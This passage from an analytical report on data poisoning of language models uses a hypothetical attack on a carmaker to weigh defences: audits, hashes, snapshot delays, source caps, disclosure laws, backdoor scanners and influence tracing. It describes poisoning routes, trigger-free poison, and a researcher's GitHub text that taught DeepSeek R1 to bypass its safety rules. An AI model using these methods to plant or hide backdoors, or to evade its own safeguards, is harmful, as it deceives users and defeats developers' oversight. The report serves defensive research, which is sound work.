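which is 60% for 250 poisoned documents and 99.6% for 25,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, they estimate that an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the data.

These calculations assume that a filter catches the same share of poison regardless of how much there is. In practice, a larger campaign is easier to notice. If 25,000 documents contain the same nonsense string, a defender should be able to find it easily by counting words. Counting claims might also expose 25,000 documents that say the same thing about Norvik.

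The attacker can also test poison in advance against any filter whose code is public, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep their filters secret. They also suggest planting known poisoned samples in the data to check that the filters still catch them. These samples would have to include slanted prose as well as nonsense strings, or the check would not test whether the filters catch semantic poisoning.

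### An audit organised by concept

An auditor who suspects an attack on Norvik can ignore most of the dataset and start by gathering every document about the company, including those that describe it without naming it. The auditor then lists the claims in these documents, groups different wordings of the same claim and counts the documents in each group. Comparing the counts across websites, publication dates and earlier versions of the dataset shows which claims have become more common and where.

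Suppose that 20,000 clean documents discuss Norvik and 20 of them report brake failures. If the rival adds 250 documents making the same claim, the number of such reports rises from 20 to 270. The poisoned documents are only 0.000025% of a billion-document dataset, but 1.2% of the documents about Norvik and 93% of those that report brake failures. Two or three people could read all 270 in a few days.

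Searching a dataset of this size used to be very hard. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts how often any phrase occurs in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. All occurrences of "Norvik brakes" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving its search range, about 40 times for a list this long. Building the index took about two days on a single 128-core machine and used 10 terabytes of disk space, or 7 bytes per token.

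An index like this finds only exact wording, so the auditor needs a separate search for each phrase that might refer to Norvik or its brakes. A practical audit would collect candidates with many such searches, then have a language model sort them by claim. With 20,000 documents to sort instead of a billion, the developer could use a more capable model and have people spot-check the results.

Sorting errors can still hide the attack. If the model misclassified 1% of the other documents as making the brake claim, the count before the attack would be about 220 instead of 20. The 250 poisoned documents would then raise it to about 470, little more than double. The auditor should therefore check a sample of the sorted documents by hand before interpreting any increase.

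Two cases described earlier suggest that such counts can be useful. The poisoned requests about Joe Biden would have stood out in Alpaca's training data, and Chinese state media text was far more common in documents about particular leaders than in the dataset as a whole. But Waight and colleagues started with a collection of state media articles, and an auditor would not normally have a copy of the poison.

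A sudden increase can occur without poisoning. If Norvik really recalled its cars, hundreds of honest articles might report faulty brakes within a week. The auditor has to check whether the articles refer to a real event and come from independent publishers, which requires reliable records of their origin.

Concept audits work best when the auditor already suspects something specific. Banerjee and Aarne consider searching for the data behind a known behaviour more tractable than looking for poison in general. An auditor who expects a false claim about Norvik's brakes knows which documents to collect and what to count. A slant without any repeated claim is harder to find. The documents might only describe Norvik in a cold tone or leave out its good safety record, so no single count would change much.

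The audit cannot detect trigger-free poison, such as SteganoBackdoor's examples or the Reagan backdoor in *Phantom Transfer*, because it never collects the poisoned documents.

An audit of every subject would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a developer tracked 20 claims about each of a million people, companies and products, or 20 million claims in all, and raised an alarm whenever a claim became ten times as common from one version of the dataset to the next. If honest news caused such a jump in only 0.1% of the claims, the audit would raise 20,000 false alarms, perhaps along with a real one about Norvik. The developer could limit the audit to subjects where a false answer would do the most harm, such as medicines and elections, but that might exclude a carmaker of Norvik's size. Norvik could search open datasets for claims about itself, but not the private datasets behind most commercial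 chatbots.

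## Checking where training documents came from

An auditor who finds 270 reports of brake failures at Norvik has to work out whether they come from independent publishers or from one rival. Provenance records can help the auditor find out whether a file has changed since someone listed it, who published it, and who wrote a particular passage.

Suppose a Wikipedia snapshot contains a false sentence about Norvik's brakes. Provenance records may show that the file matches the one Wikipedia released, and that an account opened an hour before the snapshot added the sentence. But even complete records would not show whether the sentence is true.

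### Hashes for listed files

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning, in which the new owner of an expired domain replaces the images that a dataset lists. The maintainer computes the hash h = H(x) of each image x when collecting it. Anyone who downloads the dataset later computes H(x′) for the image x′ now at that address, and keeps it only if

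$$H(x') = h$$

Six datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three other LAION collections. Two older collections of face photographs, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought, but it protects only users who switch it on.

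The check also rejects many harmless files, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M images from 2018 and downloaded them again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. Nearly all of these changes were presumably harmless, since the researchers found no sign of a real attack.

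A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image changes only slightly, so using one would keep more of these images. But attackers can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, and for that reason Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a real defence.

### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Hashes cannot stop a false edit that is already on Wikipedia when the snapshot program copies the article. Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to the snapshots instead. The first is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when the program will reach the one on Norvik. If copying takes 24 hours and editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, the chance that the program copies the article while the false text is up is about

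$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%$$

This is higher than the 6.5% success rate that the researchers estimated for well-timed edits under the existing system. The 6.5% figure is a deliberately low estimate, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they aren't evidence that random order would help much. An attacker could also keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

The second change has better support. Wikipedia would copy the articles, wait a day, apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. In Wikipedia's edit history, editors made about 50% of reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. The delay would lose almost no data, since the snapshot would be only a day older. But it would not catch a mildly slanted sentence that no editor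 questions, and it would work less well for rarely edited articles and for languages with few editors.

Wikipedia may not have made either change. *AI Data Security* still recommended both in May 2025. The American National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The recommendation is weak evidence that Wikipedia hasn't made the changes, because the guidance relies on the research by Carlini and colleagues rather than on a new test of Wikipedia's process.

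A developer could get much of the benefit without Wikipedia's help by comparing two successive snapshots and dropping any passage that is missing from the later one. An attacker's edit would then have to be in both snapshots to reach the training data.

### Signed lists and content credentials

An intruder who can alter a dataset's files may be able to alter the published hashes too. To guard against this, the maintainer can put all the hashes in one list, called a manifest, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the list came from the maintainer and that nobody has changed it since.

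The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that developers keep the history in a database that allows additions but no silent changes. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data. Banerjee and Aarne also propose recording the web address and collection time of each pretraining document, and every filter applied to it. For synthetic data, they propose recording which model generated each example, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs.

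These measures take storage and staff time but don't reduce the amount of training data. Banerjee and Aarne expect the extra work to discourage companies from adopting them. The measures protect well against an intruder or dishonest employee who alters the data after collection, but not against a rival's web page that was already false when the crawler saved it, because the developer would hash and sign the false version.

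Content credentials are signed records of a file's creator and editing history, attached to the file. They follow the C2PA technical standard and are mainly for media such as photographs and videos. The agencies warn in their guidance that credentials alone don't show whether content is true. Norvik's rival could found a publication called the Nordic Road Safety Review and put valid credentials on every false report. An auditor could then at least see that 250 reports came from one publisher, unless the rival had set up several. A developer that accepted only files with credentials would probably lose almost all of its web text.

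### Source lists, weights and caps

Developers can also decide in advance which publishers to trust. An allow-list of approved websites is practical for fine-tuning data because people often write or choose the examples by hand. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, listing the websites gig workers should use or avoid when helping to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

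For pretraining, an allow-list short enough for people to vet would exclude most of the web. A blocklist excludes far less data but misses new sites and copied text, such as the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found on other sites.

A developer can sample pages from unfamiliar sites less often instead of excluding them. At one-tenth of the normal sampling rate, the rival would need 2,500 pages to have the same expected influence as 250 pages at the normal rate. This would be a small obstacle for someone who can generate pages with a language model.

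A cap limits how many training documents one source may contribute. If an attack needs n documents and the cap is c, the attacker needs at least n/c sources. With 250 documents and a cap of 10, the attacker would have to run 25 websites, which would cost $250 a year if each domain cost $10. The same cap would reduce Wikipedia to ten articles. Developers would therefore need much higher caps for trusted sites, which are also the sites where an attacker would want to plant edits and comments.

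A developer could discard less text by capping the number of documents about one subject from each source. For example, a limit of three documents about Norvik per website would force the rival to use at least 84 sites for 250 documents. The cap would remove more honest text from the specialist car press than from any other source.

In fine-tuning, the cap would apply to each contributor. The poisoning attack about Joe Biden worked with 52 poisoned examples out of 52,000, so a limit of 0.1% per contributor would still let one person supply them all. With a limit of ten examples, the attacker would need at least six identities, but collecting 52,000 examples would take at least 5,200 contributors.

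For web crawls, Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The NSA and its partners recommend this too. Applied to text, the rule would discard honest reporting that only one local newspaper carries, but accept an article that a network publishes on dozens of its own sites. The developer would also have to count the copies before removing duplicates.

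Reasoning like this is the main support for using weights, caps and agreement between websites as defences. The experiments on how much poison an attack needs did not test them.

### Marker strings

Some harmful or unwanted documents come from people who would prefer to keep them out of training data, such as researchers who publish test questions or samples of poisoned text. They can put a unique string in every file so that developers can search for it and remove the files. This removes almost no other data, but it works only if the string survives copying and text extraction, and it does not catch attackers' documents because attackers would not add the string.

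If a developer deletes every page that contains the marker, a rival could get favourable reviews of Norvik removed by posting the marker in the comments under them. Developers could reduce this risk by deleting only pages that also match a list from the marker's owner.

### A comment on a newspaper's website

Comments are the hardest case for these checks. Suppose the rival posts a false claim about Norvik's brakes beneath a car review on a respected newspaper's website. The crawler saves the page with the comment already on it, so the page's hash is correct and the manifest's signature is valid. The address is also genuine, since the newspaper did publish the page.

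A source list makes it harder to catch a poisoned comment on a newspaper's page, because the comment is trusted as if it were the newspaper's own work. If the developer samples trusted newspapers twice as often as other sites, the model also trains on the comment twice as often. Capping the amount of text from each website doesn't help either, since an attacker can post 250 comments on 250 different sites. Content credentials could even mislead an auditor if the newspaper signs the whole page rather than just its journalist's article.

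Comparing the page with an older copy would show that the comment is new. But legitimate websites also change their pages constantly, and Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much a page can change between versions. A developer that rejected all new passages would lose corrections and updates along with the poisoned text.

Text extraction often merges a review and its reader comments into plain text, so a commenter's claim can look like part of the review. A record of who wrote each passage would let the developer keep the review and drop the comments, or limit how much text it accepts from one commenter.

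A simpler version would only label each passage as editorial text or user comment. Graf and colleagues identified comments when they scanned pages from Common Crawl, so this seems feasible for many sites. Few of those pages had comments, so deleting all comments would affect a small part of the crawl. Deleting user text from forums and question-and-answer sites too would remove much more text, because users write almost everything on them.

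Recording individual authors would preserve more text but is harder to enforce. Some sites let people post without an account, and on others the rival could open a new account for each comment. An auditor could still search the record for signs of this, such as 250 new accounts that each posted a single comment about Norvik's brakes.

Code repositories raise a similar problem. Banerjee and Aarne report that the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public GitHub repositories, and that the model DeepSeek R1 learned from it how to get around its own safety rules. GitHub is a reputable host, but anyone can publish there. Unlike most comments, a repository has its owner's account name in its web address, so a developer could limit how much training data comes from each account without any new records.

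The table compares the main routes into training data with the checks.

| Route | Hashes and signatures | Delayed snapshots | Source lists and caps | Author records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | Work for listed files if the maintainer made the hashes before the domain changed hands | No help, because the new owner can leave the poison up | Little help, because the domain keeps its old reputation | Could reveal the new owner |
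| Edit before a snapshot | No help, because they preserve the false version | Help if editors notice the edit in time | No help, because the site is trusted | Help, because Wikipedia logs the account behind each edit |
| Comment on a reputable site | No help | Help only if moderators delete the comment in time | No help, and extra weight increases the harm | Help, unless the attacker uses many accounts |
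| New propaganda site | No help | No help | Help until the attacker adds more sites or others copy the text | Little help, because the attacker can invent authors |
| Contributed fine-tuning data | Reveal changes made after the contribution | No help | Help if each contributor's limit is very low | Help if someone verifies identities |

### Official security guidance

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that use AI, including government agencies and defence contractors. They want suppliers to provide hashes and signatures, and to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate would not cover slanted text that nobody has noticed. They say no precise method of filtering web crawls is practical yet, and they advise organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it until there are better ways to establish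 trust.

The agencies' suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples by adding clean data fits semantic poisoning poorly. Extra clean text did not weaken the nonsense-string backdoor that Souly and colleagues later tested. More text about other subjects would probably not protect Norvik either, although more honest text about the company might.

The agencies also suggest that a sudden change in a system's performance points to an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to reflect normal changes in its input. A rival who published a few pages a week could make the slant appear gradually over several versions of a model.

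### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the models' training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright, rather than to expose poisoning. Regulators have been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

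A company that runs its own crawler must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it was unclear whether to rank text, images and other media separately or together.

If a crawl covered 10 million domains, the full list would have a million names. The rival's site might be on the list, because many domains contribute only a few pages, but the list would not show what the site contained. In the comment attack, the list would contain only the names of respected newspapers. The rule also doesn't apply to pages that a developer gets from Common Crawl. That archive counts as a public dataset, so the summary names the archive rather than the websites in it.

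A poisoned fine-tuning dataset could also go unnamed, because companies must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used for the same medium, such as text. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only public datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. Alpaca, a fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 examples, would come to about 5 million tokens at 100 tokens each. Companies must describe smaller datasets in general terms, but they don't have to list individual documents or give the exact mix of sources. They report the total amount of text as one of three size bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

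Published summaries have often contained less than the template requires. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 2026 and developed a method for grading them. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had named the websites it crawled and that most cited Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl's contents change, and nearly all of the articles from Pravda's English site entered it within a single year. An auditor would therefore need the version to know which of these articles a model could have learned from.

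AI Accountability Lab's later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 training-data summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summaries for two small models from the French company Pleias got an A+ for both. But these grades measure how well a summary informs the public and people with legal claims, and a summary can get top marks without identifying a few hundred specific documents in the training data.

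California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires even less detail, just a "high-level summary". The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues argue more generally in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that current disclosure rules often fall short of their aims.

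To find 250 pages about Norvik, an auditor would need the address and text of each training document. Neither law requires developers to publish these, so for most commercial models only the developer, or an outside auditor it gives access to, could do the search.

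## Working back from suspicious answers to the documents behind them

An auditor can also start with the finished model. The auditor finds a subject on which the model answers oddly, traces those answers to particular training documents, and retrains the model without those documents to see whether the answers change. Anyone who can question the model can attempt the first step, but the other two require its training data.

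Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias relatively easy to detect in standard evaluations. Explaining a bias is harder, because a chatbot that calls Norvik's cars unsafe may have learned this from a rival's pages, from honest reports of a recall, or from a developer's careless choice of examples.

### RAVEN step by step

RAVEN, the detector that Min and colleagues built, needs only a model's answers. They chose twelve sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration policy, Tesla and a public figure. They paired each topic with three perspectives or aspects, such as Tesla with the safety of its Autopilot system, and wrote ten prompts for each of the 36 pairs. They ran each of the 360 prompts six times per model, collecting 2,160 answers each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

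Next, GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of six answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither makes a claim the other leaves out. RAVEN then calculates the semantic entropy of the set:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of the answers in group c. Suppose a tester asks a model six times whether Norvik's brakes are reliable. Four answers say yes, one says no and one says that there is too little evidence. The entropy is

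$$-\left(\tfrac{4}{6}\ln\tfrac{4}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6}\right)\approx 0.87$$

The entropy of six answers is 0 if they all agree and 1.79 if they all differ. RAVEN treats an entropy of 0.3 or less as suspiciously uniform. A five-to-one split gives 0.45, so six answers meet this threshold only if they all agree.

Finally, RAVEN compares the unanimous model's answer with a typical answer from each of the other four models. The suspicion score is the average of two percentages, the uniformity of the model's answers and the share of other models that disagree. Under this formula, a unanimous model scores 100 if all four others contradict it and 87.5 if three do. However, the published scores for cases with three disagreeing models range from 85.0 to 92.5 and seem to rise with the strength of the contradiction, which the formula leaves out.

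### Flags on poisoned and released models

Min and colleagues tested RAVEN on a known backdoor, using their four poisoned models. These models gave negative answers to 73% to 88% of new questions about the public figure. RAVEN flagged all four, with average suspicion scores of 86.5 to 91.7.

This test was easy because half of the training examples were poisoned, compared with 1% in the Virtual Prompt Injection attack on Joe Biden, and because RAVEN's prompts were about the right person, since the researchers knew whom they had targeted. The scores also barely separate poisoned models from clean ones. The poisoned Llama 3.1 averaged 87.5, while the released version scored 85.0 on a prompt about the same man.

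Among the released models, Min and colleagues found anomalies on nine of the twelve topics. Twelve cases scored 85 or more, including these five:

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Unanimous answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A middle course on climate policy | It would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Philosophical grounds for doubts about vaccines | None are valid | 100.0 |
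| Llama 2 7B | Security reasons for government surveillance | Rejects them | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety | Praises the company | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The public figure's behaviour | Negative | 85.0 |

Min and colleagues call these cases semantic backdoors, but none of the released models was known to be poisoned, so the flags are not evidence that anyone planted these answers.

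### Why RAVEN can flag clean models and miss poisoned ones

A model may give the same answer every time because its sources agree. It may also have learned to take a firm position in safety training, which could plausibly explain a categorical answer about vaccines. Disagreement from the other models doesn't rule this out, since each developer trains its assistant differently. Ordinary bias in the data could explain the praise for Tesla.

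Some of the twelve high-scoring cases may also be due to chance. RAVEN had 1,800 opportunities to raise a flag (360 prompts on each of five models), and the twelve cases are only 0.7% of that total. Without a set of models known to be free of planted slants, nobody can say how many flags clean models would raise.

Comparing models can also hide an attack. If a rival's pages about Norvik entered Common Crawl, several developers might train on them, and their models would then give the same answer, that the cars are unsafe. Under RAVEN, this agreement would count as a sign that the claim is common in the data rather than planted. RAVEN is better suited to poison that reached only one model, such as a bad fine-tuning dataset.

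It may also miss a slant that is expressed in varied ways. One hostile answer might criticize Norvik's brakes and another its doors. Neither entails the other, so a strict judge would put them in separate groups, and six hostile answers could have the highest possible entropy. A working attack also doesn't always produce hostile answers. In the attack on Biden, 44.5% of the answers were negative. If each answer independently had a 44.5% chance of being negative, all six would be negative for fewer than 1% of prompts. The true share would probably be higher, because some questions are more likely than others to lead to criticism.

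For a known suspect such as Norvik, a tester could instead rate the tone of several hundred answers and compare the average with an earlier version of the same model. This would avoid the need for unanimity and the problem of shared data, if the earlier version predates the suspected pages.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A flagged topic is only a rough guess at the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself without knowing the payload. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples during fine-tuning.

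The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then collects the character sequences that recur most often and tests short pieces of them as possible triggers. A candidate is promising if it makes the model's output more predictable and unlike its normal answers, and if the model processes the candidate largely separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

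Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Part of the original trigger often set off the payload, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly.

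The method depends mainly on a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that vary with context, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. With Norvik, the first step might still help, because the leaked text could mention the company unusually often. But adding "Norvik" before a request for a poem would probably not make the model criticise cars, so the later steps could reject the right answer. The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so only the developers of most commercial chatbots can use it on them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), on finding triggers in a fine-tuned model's parameters, also uses a short fixed phrase as its worked example.

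In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked specifically for concept triggers. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods search for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload without the trigger. They then compare this change with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many parts, which people can often interpret as concepts such as "fruit".

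The approach worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with artificial backdoors, which were triggered by fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. In the astrology case, one researcher built the model and another found the trigger knowing only the response. All three responses were fixed sentences related to their triggers, which made the task easier.

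A more realistic test failed. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They knew that the model sometimes warned people not to eat bananas, and tried to identify peanuts as the condition for the warning. They found changes that produced the warning, but could not link them to any feature about peanuts. This test is much closer to a false claim about Norvik's brakes than the three successful tests were.

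### Finding exact matches in the training data

Once the auditor has a suspicious answer, the quickest way to look for its source is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. It extends the *Infini-gram* index to search 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

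The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the data. It keeps those with the least likely combinations of words, about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the user's question and the answer. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

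Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A model might write "Norvik's brakes failed in testing" after learning the claim from fifty differently worded articles. OLMoTrace would then return only the one article that contains that exact sentence.

The search can fail when text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. The search would often have the same problem with slanted answers about Norvik, because the model learns an attitude from the poisoned pages but generates different wording.

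### Estimating each document's influence

Data attribution by influence functions looks for documents that affected the model, whatever their wording. It extends the calculation that attackers use to design trigger-free poison, which compares the gradients of two texts. For a training document z and a suspicious answer q, the influence is

$$I(z,q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here g_z and g_q are the gradients for the document z and the answer q. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how far the parameters would move if z had less weight in training. A large positive value means that without z in its training data, the model would probably assign q a lower probability.

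Calculating H exactly is infeasible for a large language model, so researchers approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It also estimates the effect of removing one document at a time, so it can miss the effect of a group. If 250 pages repeat a claim about Norvik, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each page could get a low score even though together they caused the answer.

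Sindlinger and colleagues checked three approximations by training models with and without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical pattern. High-scoring documents were relevant on average but often did not contain the fact or pattern. Even with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the researchers scored only a sample of about five million sentences.

Results from larger models are not encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues (2025), using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, found documents supporting a fact among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. Another influence method was worse at finding such documents than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula.

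An auditor also has to choose which behaviour to explain. By default, most methods use the loss on the whole answer, so a polite introduction counts as much as the accusation that follows. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that different measures of behaviour can rank the same training examples differently even when every calculation is exact. In the Norvik case, a better measure might be how much more probable "unsafe" is than "safe" when the model gives its verdict.

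Tests on known poison have mostly used small fine-tuning datasets. *f-INE* (2025) describes the most relevant test. Its method, which accounts for random differences between training runs, ranked the examples in a poisoned instruction dataset by their influence on negative answers about Joe Biden. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for an earlier method, LESS, and 20% for a random order.

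Influence scores did better on models that summarise text. According to *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), the top 20% of the ranking contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples, and the top 10% contained 71% to 73%.

These rates would be of little use across a pretraining set. The top 20% of a billion documents is 200 million, and only 150 of those would be poisoned if they included 60% of the rival's 250 pages. The ranking helps more after a search by concept. Among 20,250 documents about Norvik, the top 20% would be 4,050, and the same 150 poisoned pages would make up 3.7% of those, compared with a poisoned share of 1.2% before ranking.

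Scoring individual words could narrow the search further. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents a method that estimates how much each token of a training example influenced an answer. It needs only one backward pass through the model per example, whereas older methods repeat the calculation for every token. If the poison is a reader's comment under a newspaper's car review, such scores could point to the comment rather than the whole page.

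### Retraining without the suspected documents

High influence scores and matching words only suggest a cause. To confirm it, the auditor removes the suspected documents, trains the model again and repeats the questions.

This test is easy when a chatbot finds its information through live search, because the operator can delete a page from the search database and immediately ask again. Tracing also works better in these systems. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a tool that identified poisoned texts in such databases with over 97% accuracy. An operator can't simply delete a document from a trained model, because all the training documents have affected the same parameters.

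The test needs a control because any change to the data or the random settings can shift a model's answers. Suppose the original model calls Norvik's cars unsafe in 170 of 200 answers. The auditor trains one model without the 250 suspected pages and another without 250 randomly chosen pages about Norvik. If the first model calls the cars unsafe 10 times and the second 168 times, the suspected pages were almost certainly a cause. The random removal in *Phantom Transfer* was this kind of control.

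If the answers stay hostile after retraining without the suspected pages, those pages may still have contributed. Since 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor, an attacker who had used 500 could lose half of them and the backdoor would still work. The auditor would have to widen the group of suspected pages and train again.

A positive result also doesn't show whether anyone intended to poison the model. Removing honest reports of a real recall would make the model's answers about Norvik more favorable in the same way.

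The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Testing each document separately would take one training run per document, which Sindlinger and colleagues call infeasible for large language models. Testing a single group of documents is more realistic, but it would still take nine runs, three for each version of the data (the original, the one without the suspected pages, and the control). The computation for one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, one pass over OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens with its 32-billion-parameter model would take tens of thousands of times as much computation as Sindlinger and colleagues' largest run.

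Versions of the test that take less compute give weaker evidence. The auditor could train a small model with and without the pages, but model size affects both how much a model learns from poison and how much of that survives post-training. The auditor could instead take a copy of the model saved before it reached the suspected pages and repeat only the rest of the training. This helps if the pages came late in training, and takes the least compute if they were in the fine-tuning data. The auditor could also train a clean model further on the pages, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media articles. That would show that the pages can produce the answer, but not that they did so in the model being investigated.

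*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* avoids full retraining by adjusting the poisoned model to raise its loss on the suspected examples. This may repair the model, but it is weak evidence that those examples caused the suspicious answer. Raising the loss on pages that call Norvik unsafe would probably make the model give that answer less often, even if it had learned it from other pages.

### Tracing poison that never mentions the trigger

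Poisoned examples without the trigger make every step of this process harder, though the first step is affected least. The finished model still gives slanted answers about the subject, so a tester who asks about Norvik can notice the slant. But the tester can't use the data to decide which subjects to try. Microsoft's scanner would have a similar problem, because the poisoned examples that a model leaks would not contain the trigger.

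The poisoning is designed to defeat exact matching. Bouaziz and colleagues kept both the secret prompt and the secret response out of their training data, so searching for either would find nothing useful. Searching for words from a hostile answer about Norvik would return other documents that happen to contain them, and the auditor might blame an honest journalist for the poisoning.

Influence scores have a better chance in principle, because they measure much the same match between gradients that the attacker used to choose the text. But the text may be about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. Influence rankings already contain many documents with no visible connection to the answer, so an auditor reading the top results would probably dismiss the poisoned text as an error. Methods that compare the model's internal representations of texts could miss it altogether, because trigger-free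 poison need not resemble the trigger in those representations.

Retraining would still reveal the cause if the auditor removed the right documents. When the documents' content gives no clue about which ones to remove, the auditor can remove everything from one contributor or one dataset at a time. This requires ten short training runs for a model fine-tuned on ten outside datasets. But a web crawl has millions of sources, and testing each one would require another pretraining run.
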